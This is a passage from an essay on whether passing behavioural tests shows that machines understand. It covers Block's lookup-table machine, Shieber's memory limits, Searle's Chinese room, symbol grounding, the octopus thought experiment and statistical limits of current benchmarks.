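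The branching version is smaller because it needs only one reply at each point, so only the interrogator's words multiply the possibilities. If the interrogator types half of the 300 words, there are 10^150 branches, which is far fewer but still too many to store in practice.

Block knew that his machine was absurdly large, and estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott worked out the table's contents in more detail in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common English words, and still finds more than 10^367 possible messages at a single point in the conversation. With fifty exchanges in the hour, the total exceeds 10^17,000. The table also has to store the timing of every reply, because a judge would notice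 if the machine, imitating Aunt Bertha, divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as it added 347 and 702.

### What a pass says about memory

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees with Block that such a machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he finds that very little is needed beyond a pass to rule the machine out.

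He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of dots and lines differ in structure, and aren't the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its dots, and asks Peter which one it came from. If the networks differ and Peter can tell them apart, he will always be right. If they are the same, he can only guess, and will be right half the time. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024, and twenty times in a row about one in a million. Victoria never gets an ordinary proof, but she can make her remaining doubt as small as she likes by repeating the test.

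Shieber treats conversations as challenges of this kind. Say that a system has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations of a certain length. An examiner picks *k* of those conversations at random, and the system does well in more than three-quarters of them. If the system really fell below the halfway mark, the chance of such a result would be less than

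e^(−k/16)

For 100 conversations that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27.

A machine could get through any particular thousand conversations by storing them. But the test conversations aren't known in advance, so to do well from memory alone, the machine would need to have stored a large share of all possible conversations, and their number grows exponentially with their length.

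Shieber estimates that the universe can hold at most 10^200 bits of information, rounding up generously at every step, and he notes that later work in physics puts the limit nearer 10^120. English carries about five bits of information per word, equivalent to choosing each word from 32 equally likely options. At that rate, the number of possible word sequences exceeds 10^200 after about 140 words, or less than a minute of ordinary speech. If his estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the number of sequences would still exceed the corrected limit after about 800 words.

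The calculation depends on the number of words rather than minutes, and people type more slowly than they speak. The median game in the San Diego trial had only eight messages. If the interrogator wrote four of them, with ten words in each, there would be about 10^60 possible sets of questions at five bits a word. No computer could store a reply to each set, even though there are fewer sets than atoms in the universe.

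Shieber later noticed that a machine the size of the universe would also take billions of years to deliver its answers. A bigger memory holds more replies, but signals take longer to cross it. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) works out the best compromise between memory size and delay. If he ignores the travel time, a memorising machine could last for 36.6 seconds. When he allows for it, the limit is about 27 seconds, for a machine with a radius of about four million kilometres that packs each bit into the smallest volume physics might allow. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more reasonable storage density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would run out after 5.6 seconds. In his 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber writes that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

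Block had suggested that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the physical limit on how much information a region of space can hold applies however finely the matter in it can be divided.

None of this shows that a system which passes without a giant table must be intelligent, and Shieber doesn't claim that it does. He gives a counterexample to a careless version of his argument. A six-line program that stores almost nothing could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other judge, as Jones did with the grandmasters. So an examiner can rely on a pass only if they know that the candidate isn't in touch with anybody else. Shieber also warns against relying on transcripts, because a judge who knows what a program can handle might ask about nothing else, and the conversation would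 then impress anyone who read it later.

### Whether size is beside the point

Block replies to all such calculations that his machine only has to be logically possible. A rhombus refutes the definition of a square as a shape with four equal sides, even if nobody has ever drawn one. Likewise, an imaginary machine that could reply sensibly without being intelligent would refute the claim that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly.

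That seems right, and it means that Block and Shieber are mostly answering different questions. As Shieber puts it, "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too." The table is a problem for the view that understanding consists in being able to give the right answers, but not for the view that right answers are very good evidence of understanding, since very good evidence can still be fallible. McDermott cites the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who attribute the second view to Turing. On their reading, Turing claimed only that machines that do well in the game do in fact think, and a machine that couldn't exist in the actual world isn't a counterexample to that claim.

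Dennett tried to save the definition itself. Responding to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, he proposed that the capacity should count only if the system achieves it without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this could mean avoiding the explosion altogether or only putting it off for long enough, and that neither reading gives Dennett what he wants. Human brains might not meet the first requirement, and a trimmed version of the table might meet the second. Block's simpler and better reply is that a limit on how the system finds its answers is a condition on what goes on inside it, so anyone who adds one has already accepted psychologism. Shieber's argument shows that an examiner may be able to check such a condition from outside, but the check would only provide evidence that the condition is met.

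### Whether the table is really so stupid

Block's argument also requires his verdict on the machine to be correct for the reason he gives. Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts the verdict but disputes the reason. In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. If he is right, the example supports a kind of behaviourism.

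This would solve the problem neatly, but it is hard to find a suitable flaw in what the machine says or does. It falls silent when its stored conversations run out, whereas a person could have gone on. Block answers that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. We might insist that people *could* go on if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, but that appeals to their inner mechanisms again. A table compiled last year also can't discuss this morning's news, but Robinson Crusoe couldn't have done so either, and he was intelligent. In general, if an examiner can point to a bad reply in an hour's conversation, the programmers could have written a better one.

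McDermott questions the verdict that the machine doesn't understand. He quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott thinks a person should be compared with the whole system, including the table, rather than with the part of the program that fetches replies, which is like a clerk and understands nothing.

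He then describes another way the table might come into existence. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately, and that the program has whatever beliefs and thoughts she has, leaving aside conscious experience. Programmers often use software to rewrite a program so that it runs faster without changing what it does. If a program repeats an instruction three times in a loop, for example, the software may replace the loop with three copies of the instruction. McDermott applies this sort of rewriting to the Bertha program. For every possible opening remark, the software works out the reply in advance and writes it into the program. It does the same for every possible second remark, and so on. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, the process eventually ends, and the result is Block's table.

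The program's behaviour never changed, and McDermott can find no step at which it could plausibly have stopped being intelligent. He therefore concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

A gradual change can still be a real one, just as removing sand a spoonful at a time eventually removes the heap. The argument also has a more specific weakness. To write in Bertha's reply to a remark, the software has to run the Bertha program on that remark and record the output. If running the program is thinking, then the thinking took place while the software was compiling the table. On McDermott's own assumptions, the rewriting he calls "perfectly mindless" includes running a mind more than 10^17,000 times. He disqualifies a table that actors have written by imagining every possible conversation, because the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay.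 It is hard to see why a program that thinks should be treated differently from those actors.

McDermott shows that any computer that runs for only an hour has a finite number of possible histories, which someone could in principle draw as a tree like Block's. The tree wouldn't show how the computer gets from one point to the next, which might be by looking up a stored line or by reasoning. One could write out everything EQUATION would ever say as a gigantic table, even though EQUATION doesn't work from a table. People sometimes dismiss a language model because one could do the same for it, but that doesn't show that the model works from a table.

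### Smaller tables and tricks

Passing doesn't guarantee intelligence or understanding, because Block's machine is conceivable and would pass. But a physically possible machine that does well in long, randomly chosen conversations almost certainly isn't working from a complete table. In the odds calculation for the written test, the chance of passing under this particular rival explanation is so close to zero that it can be ignored.

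Shieber's figures are less relevant to incomplete tables, because they assume that the examiner draws conversations at random from all the possible ones. In practice, people ask predictable questions, such as where you are from and what you do, and this kind of small talk came up in most of the San Diego games. Even though a machine with stored answers to the ten million most common questions would cover only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, it would cover quite a large fraction of the ones people actually have.

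It would also need a way to handle the rest. Block suggested a hybrid that combined a fairly small number of stored trees with tricks like those of ELIZA, a program that picked out words such as "father" and answered with a stock question about them. He pointed out that the machine needn't be perfect, since people in a long test misread questions, get bored and ramble.

McDermott thinks this badly underestimates the problem. Suppose a judge introduces himself as Pradeep and warns that he will check later whether the machine remembers his name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program with one storage slot for the name can merge all those branches into one. That saves a lot of space, but the program is now keeping track of a fact about the person it is talking to, as we would expect of a system that followed the conversation. McDermott argues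 that a few devices like this would barely reduce a number with more than 17,000 digits. To reduce it substantially, programmers would have to deal with grammar, meaning and how people move between topics, and by then they would be doing real research on intelligence.

He is right about the complete table, but an examiner sees only the answers to the questions asked, and a crude rule can answer many of those. A program could store the formula's figures for how far an object falls in 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and handle anything in between by drawing a straight line between the nearest two entries. It would take up almost no space and could answer infinitely many questions. For 2.5 seconds it would give 31.9 metres instead of the correct 30.6, which an examiner who allows a 5% error would mark right. For half a second it would give 2.45 metres, which is twice the true distance.

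## The view that no test of behaviour could be enough

Block objected to one very crude way of producing good answers, and he allowed that a better program might be intelligent. A year earlier, the philosopher John Searle (1980) had argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program, however good, is never sufficient for understanding. If he is right, even watching a computer pass every test and reading every line of its program would not show that it understands anything.

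### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People assume, without being told, that he didn't eat the hamburger, and Schank's programs could reach answers like this by using stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

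Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to work out which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, recognising them only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and what he hands out answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones.

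Searle argues that in the room he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese. A cleverer rulebook wouldn't help, since he could follow any rules without knowing what the symbols mean. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

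Searle accepted that machines can think. Brains are machines, he wrote, and Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. He argued that understanding depends on the physical powers of whatever does the thinking, and that a program by itself doesn't supply them. His paper doesn't identify those powers, so an examiner can't use it to test for them.

### The man and the system

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

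Even if the man in Searle's Chinese room memorises everything and still doesn't understand Chinese, the process he carries out in his head might. A cold house can contain a hot oven, even though everything in the oven is also in the house. John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), calls the man Mr Hyde and the process Dr Jekyll. Everyone will agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

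Searle asks why anyone should believe that the part of the man that handles Chinese understands it. The part that handles English knows that the story is about hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese part with more is that it passes the Turing test, and he and his critics disagree about whether passing is enough. He adds that we can also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks that stomachs understand.

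Searle is right that defenders of the system can't rely on its answers alone. But the man's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence either way, because he would find it meaningless whether or not the process he carries out understands it. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) draws a more modest lesson from the room: anyone who thinks the system understands has to explain how it can, given that the part that handles the symbols doesn't.

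The contents of the rulebook may supply some of that explanation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that somebody outside could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. No finite list of answers covers every pair, so the book needs general rules, including rules for carrying digits. The man may not know that he is adding, but he hands out the Chinese for 12,390 because the rules preserve the structure of addition. It seems fairly natural to say that this system understands addition. It is harder to say that it understands hamburgers, because they are physical objects that exist outside any rulebook, whereas someone who has mastered the rules for addition has mastered most of the subject.

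### Rules that nobody wrote

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, a newsletter essay, argues that language models fatally undermine the thought experiment. The man's rules turn one string of symbols into another without representing what the symbols mean. But a language model gives each word a position in a "semantic space", a kind of map on which words with similar meanings lie close together.

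The essay illustrates this with a map of animals that has only two dimensions, deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, from the scorpion and √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, from the tiger, so the map places it nearer to the scorpion. A real model's map has thousands of dimensions. The model learns it in training, without anyone programming it in, through small changes to the strength of its internal connections after each wrong prediction.

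But the man in the room could run this program too. He would look up the numbers for each symbol, multiply and add them with a pencil, and hand out the symbol the result indicated. He wouldn't know that (8, 3) had anything to do with snakes. With enough paper, he could even carry out the training himself, adjusting millions of numbers after every mistake, without learning any Chinese. So the fact that a model learns its rules doesn't affect either of Searle's premises.

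It does help the systems reply. Searle could say that the Chinese part of the man knew only which squiggle came next, because he had described the rules that way. If the rules include a map that groups animals by how deadly they are, and the system uses it to choose answers, that description leaves out something important. The map at least begins to explain how the system might understand when the man doesn't.

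### A room with a camera

A map of words still relates words only to one another. Nonzero answers this worry by pointing to models that also process images, which can name an apple when someone points a phone at it. An earlier version of this proposal, which Searle knew as the robot reply, holds that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs.

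Searle thought anyone who gives this reply already accepts that handling symbols isn't enough. He also imagined putting the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives would now come from the camera, and some that he hands out would move the legs. The man wouldn't know this, and would understand no more than before.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, found a gap in this answer. Suppose that the robot is meant to see a cup. If the man only handles the symbols that arrive from the camera, he isn't doing everything that the robot does, so it is no surprise that he doesn't see the cup. If he also does the camera's work, by looking for himself, he sees the cup. He can become the whole of the original system by memorising its rulebook, but he can't become the whole robot that way, because a camera can't be memorised. Harnad therefore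 thinks that Searle's argument works against programs but not against robots. The argument would also fail against a garage door with a sensor, so its failure doesn't show that any robot understands.

Searle accepted behaviour as evidence of a mind, but thought that knowledge of the mechanism could override it. If a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, he wrote, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would withdraw that attribution if he learned that a formal program accounted for the robot's behaviour. Vannacci argued similarly about token prediction. This kind of argument works only if such a mechanism can't understand. Searle relies on the Chinese room to establish that, but the thought experiment shows only that the man in the room doesn't understand.

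### The octopus

Harnad's own worry was how symbols get their meaning. He compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, with no other language and no experience of the world, so that every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem. A connection between symbols and the world that would solve it, for example through perception or action, is now called grounding.

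In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent someone uses it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A system that learns only by predicting text is given many examples of e but none of i, so they argue that it has no way to learn which intent goes with which expression.

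In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

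The octopus manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give her useful advice, and she would realise it isn't B unless the bear killed her first.

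The octopus argument includes a prediction about a test, though people often take it to mean that testing is hopeless. Bender and Koller expected that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a prompt about the bear and the sticks, it produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the prediction, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the octopus had only the messages of two islanders, while the models were trained on much of what people have written about bears.

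One can drop the prediction and still argue that a system trained on text alone has no access to meaning, however well it answers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument convincing under some common definitions of "meaning" but not others. If meaning must connect language with something outside it, a translation program that learned only from text would be working without meaning, even if it had built a detailed model of the world and consulted it for every sentence. Anyone who finds that odd has a reason to look for another definition. The premise also covers fewer systems than it once did, because Bender and Koller were discussing systems trained only to predict text, and many current models also learn from pictures or from problems with checkable answers.

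*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if causal contact is the only way for symbols to acquire content about the world. Shared structure might be another way. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) found that the arrangement of words inside language models resembles the arrangement of pictures inside vision models closely enough to match one with the other. Similarly, someone who has walked round a city can often tell which line on a map without street names is which street, because only one arrangement fits. But if a researcher has to supply the first few matches between words and pictures, those matches are a connection with the world that the text didn't provide.

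### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question whether the octopus's isolation matters. Suppose ants in the sand happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. Then Luke, a logic student who has read one short, mistaken article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. To do that, he must have referred to Peano, even though he has never met him and the one substantial thing he believes about him is wrong.

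They argue that Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to the man. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". A model's training text comes from the same community, so its words already have histories of use, which the octopus argument leaves out by treating the text as bare form. A model might inherit the words' reference as Luke did.

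Mandelkern and Linzen present this only as a possibility. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as their community does, and they leave open whether models can have one. They ask critics not to demand more of a model than of a small child, who refers to things without any theory of reference.

The last example is Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learnt to converse through a screen. Most people would presumably say that Izzy refers to the world outside when he types "Get me out of here!", even though he has learnt only from text. The example is less helpful than it seems, because Izzy also has a human brain and, judging by his message, wants something.

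Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that a model can refer to things, not that it understands them. Luke refers to Peano but understands next to nothing about him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the related worry that reference looks "too thin" if it rests on a link from a model's output, through its training data, to an object. But the reply does rule out the argument that a model fails to understand elms *simply because* it has never been near one.

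In another of Putnam's examples, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, an English speaker here and one there could give the same answers to every question about "water". If externalism is right, they would still be talking about different substances, and no test of what they say could reveal this. An investigator would have to find out where each speaker got the word, which is fairly easy when the speaker is a language model.

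### A test with eyes and hands

Harnad wanted a different kind of connection, one that an examiner can check. In his Total Turing Test, the candidate has to do everything a person can do, including picking out, sorting, handling, naming and describing objects. He argued that a purely verbal test has symbols going in and symbols coming out, so everything in between could be symbols too, and then Searle's doubts might be justified. He also thought that a wider test leaves less room for tricks, because there may be many ways to imitate a small part of what people do but fewer ways to do all of it.

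Harnad demanded more behaviour, so his argument doesn't support the view that behaviour can never be enough. If the octopus could pick out a coconut, tie a rope to it and improve the catapult, that would answer the particular doubt that made Bender and Koller's story persuasive. Harnad wrote that passing this wider test would still be provisional, like the success of any scientific hypothesis, and that we have no better basis for crediting other people with minds.

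He wasn't sure that the verbal test was inadequate. People write to pen pals for years without doubting that their pen pals have minds. If a program on an ordinary computer did pass in writing, he expected to be torn between his trust in the test and his scepticism about computers. He might then insist on the robot version, though he admitted that he "wouldn't necessarily be right". He suspected that the problem might never arise, because conversing as well as a person might require much of the machinery that people use to see and move.

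Harnad also separated two questions about meaning that are often confused. The first is how a symbol can stand for a thing, and the second is how it comes to *feel* meaningful, as English does to an English speaker. He expected research to help with the first, but thought the second included issues that no experiment could resolve.

### Chatbot Z

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) built a thought experiment around the second question. They imagine Z, a chatbot that does well on every benchmark of language ability and every test that anyone will ever devise. It runs on ordinary hardware, and its code, training data and internal numbers are all public. It seems to have no experiences, like the "zombie" of philosophy, an imaginary being physically identical to a person that feels nothing.

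They define two kinds of understanding. A system *functionally* understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It *consciously* understands the task if it also has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Z meets the first definition but apparently not the second. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom they quote, would credit a robot with implicit knowledge of what a language means if it behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker. Jefferson, who wanted sonnets written from felt emotion, was asking for conscious understanding.

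Other positions give other verdicts:

| Position | Does Z understand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dummett | Yes | It behaves as a speaker does |
| Jefferson | No | It feels nothing |
| Block | It depends | The right kind of processing has to produce the answers |
| Searle in 1980 | Not by running a program | Handling symbols doesn't give them meaning |
| Harnad | Not as a chatbot alone | It can't perceive or act |

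Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that anyone who answers "no" must be making consciousness a condition of understanding, since it is the only thing that separates zombies from humans. That holds for the philosophers' zombie, but Z is a program on a computer and differs from a person in many other ways. Harnad, for example, can answer "no" because Z has no eyes or hands. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply to Block that Z can't be a giant lookup table, because it runs on finite hardware, and can't rely on shortcuts, because some test would expose them. This rules out the cheats Block had in mind, but he might still want to know how Z does pass the tests.

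Searle is the hardest to place. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote a 2010 remark in which he says the Chinese room shows that running a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something). Nonzero objects that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. Searle does mention it there, when he says that some other chemistry might produce consciousness, but his argument about the room doesn't depend on consciousness.

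### Whether understanding needs experience

One reason to think understanding requires experience comes from the difference between a book and its reader. A book about bears means something to its readers but nothing to itself. For a mind's thoughts to mean something *to that mind*, it can seem that the mind must experience them as meaning something. Harnad was drawn to this view, and in a footnote he asks whether anything is left of the problem of meaning if there is nothing it is like to mean something.

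The writer Andy Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness. He uses Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be you. Access consciousness means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once, as when seeing a red light can affect your foot, your memory and what you say to your passenger. Masley thinks that where understanding does depend on consciousness, it depends on access consciousness, which current models can replicate. He doesn't argue that these models have experiences.

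He blames the opposite view on "folk-Cartesianism", a picture of the mind as a single package that a conscious observer inside holds together. He thinks that without this picture, we can ask about each mental ability separately. Only people and animals could once lift things, but nobody now objects that a forklift doesn't really lift. The example shows that an activity can be limited to people and animals for thousands of years without feelings being essential to it. It doesn't prove much about understanding, though, because people disagree about what understanding is in a way they don't about lifting.

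Ordinary usage also gives Masley some support, since we say that a surgeon in a dreamless sleep still understands anatomy, although she is experiencing nothing. One could reply that she will wake up. According to Nonzero, Searle holds that an unconscious mental state can be about something only if it could become conscious. The surgeon meets that condition and Z presumably doesn't. But on this view experience isn't part of the surgeon's understanding while she sleeps, and we would need some reason why a capacity for experience should matter to her grasp of anatomy.

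The argument that understanding requires experience is stronger for subjects such as love or pain, but that is no reason to require it for anatomy or long division.

### Dogma or definition

Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can watch Z pass test after test without changing their mind. Nonzero criticises this view as "impervious to counterargument", but that need not make it a dogma. No survey could find a married bachelor, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. The claim that understanding involves experience might also rest on what the word "understanding" means.

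A good way to tell the two apart is to ask what else the person concludes. Masley notes that people who say AI can't "really think" often infer that it will never discover anything new, can't plan, or will fail at unfamiliar problems. Evidence can refute these predictions. Someone who says that Z doesn't understand because it feels nothing, but accepts that it will get the next thousand problems right, is making a claim about understanding itself. If they instead conclude that Z can't be trusted with a new problem because it doesn't understand, their definition doesn't support that conclusion. It would be dogmatic to keep drawing it after Z has solved the problem.

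Better tests can't settle the dispute about understanding, because both sides already expect Z to pass every test and disagree only about whether that is enough. Other kinds of evidence could still matter, and Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest drawing on research into the brain activity that accompanies consciousness. If this research showed that Z does have experiences, people who think understanding requires experience could accept that Z understands. But scientists identify that brain activity largely by asking people what they experienced, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to a machine.

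People can still argue about the definition. They can test it on cases that both sides agree about, like the sleeping surgeon, to see whether it gives the wrong answer or needs awkward repairs. They can also try to show that nothing could do all that Z does without having experiences. Z would then be impossible, and the two definitions would pick out the same systems. Showing this would take a theory of what consciousness is for, which experiments might support.

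Another argument starts from what people want to know when they ask whether something understands. A patient who asks whether a chatbot understands how two drugs interact wants to know whether to rely on its answer, including in an unusual case like theirs. Whether the chatbot feels anything doesn't matter to that question. But when someone who has written to the same chatbot every night since a funeral asks whether it understands, they may want to know whether it feels anything.

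## The view that the present tests are too weak

Many critics of language models accept that a system's answers could show that it understands something, such as how two drugs interact, but they object that today's tests come nowhere near showing it. A test covers only a small part of its subject, so anyone who infers understanding from a good score has to justify generalising from the questions asked to all the others.

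### From a sample to a subject

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, set out what that step requires. They begin with a *scope*, a set of questions and how likely each is to come up. Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and they call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a tiny limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

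The limit on ridiculous answers matters most. A pupil who gets 90% in arithmetic and misses the hard questions probably understands arithmetic, but we would reconsider if the pupil also sometimes wrote that 7 + 5 is less than 7. Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the limit above zero because people who understand a subject sometimes give ridiculous answers too. "I don't know" can be a good answer or a ridiculous one, depending on the question. It scores badly as a reply to 1 + 1, but in 2024 it was an excellent reply to the question of whether P equals NP, a famous open problem about which tasks computers can do quickly.

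Nobody can ask every question in an interesting scope, so they recommend drawing questions at random. Suppose a system gives ridiculous answers at a rate *r*. The chance that it gives none in *n* random questions is (1 − r)^n. An examiner who has seen *n* answers without a ridiculous one can work out how high the rate would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 1 in 20 chance:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

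For 300 questions, this gives 0.0099, so the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. "95% confidence" means that this way of reasoning goes wrong at most 1 time in 20.

| Random questions with no ridiculous answer | The rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Leyton-Brown and Shoham think a 1% rate of ridiculous answers is still far too high. They want a system to have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without saying anything ridiculous, which requires a rate of about 1 in 2,000. Establishing this takes nearly 6,000 answers with no ridiculous ones among them, and they suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. If an expert charges $10 to mark each answer, the test costs $100,000, and the developer has to pay again after retraining the model.

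The bound also holds only for the population of questions that the examiner sampled from. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, could correctly answer 300 random questions about whole numbers of seconds and still fail at 2.5 seconds. Most benchmarks aren't random samples, because the people who write them pick questions that seem hard or interesting. Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that people may leave out obvious questions because it never occurs to them to ask.

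Even a properly drawn sample can miss a cluster of failures. Suppose that 1 in 200 questions about drugs concerns patients with kidney disease, and that a chatbot gets all of these badly wrong. The chance that 300 random questions include none of them is 0.995^300, or about 22%. The chatbot would then have an excellent record and be dangerous to everyone with kidney disease. The bound on its overall error rate would still be true, since that rate is only 0.5%, but a patient with kidney disease needs the error rate on questions about such patients.

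Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that an examiner can ask fewer questions by asking for explanations. If a system explains how it multiplies, and its method is correct, the examiner can credit it with all the multiplication questions at once and use the remaining questions to test something else. Teachers who write "show your working" rely on the same idea. This approach assumes that the system really used the method it described and that it would use it every time. The paper calls the second assumption optimistic. We often make both assumptions about people without noticing.

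### Saying what a haiku is

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models break the second assumption. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a line of such a poem, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme, and when asked whether the result rhymes, it answers no. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were fronts with no houses behind them.

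They argue that examinations work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners know most of them, so a few well-chosen questions can catch them. For example, someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has 8 syllables instead of 7 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. But a model might misunderstand things in ways that no examiner has seen.

In the formal version, X is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that a person might have. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of strings S such that any *f* in F_h that agrees with *f*\* on S must be *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on every string in a keystone but disagrees with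 it on some other string in X.

Suppose that people have only ever held three ideas of what a haiku is: the correct one, with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables; a mistaken one, with lines of 5, 8 and 5; and the idea that any three short lines will do. Then a single 5-8-5 poem is enough for a keystone, because only people with the correct idea will reject it. But a machine could reject that poem and still accept one with lines of 4, 7 and 5. It would pass the test despite having the wrong idea, because no person had ever made that mistake and so the test wasn't designed to catch it.

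It follows that a keystone made for people is a valid test of language models if models can misunderstand only in the ways that people do. That seems right, and it applies to many tests besides those about haikus. The questions in a bar examination or a medical licensing test have worked on human candidates, but that is no evidence of how well they work on a candidate that makes different mistakes.

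To find out whether models make different mistakes, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from three domains (literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases). The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether an example was a genuine instance of the concept, write an instance that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The material included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

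The models got about 28% of the judgments wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper doubles this error rate to 0.55, so that 1 stands for guessing.) They also failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at writing instances, failing 23% of the time, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

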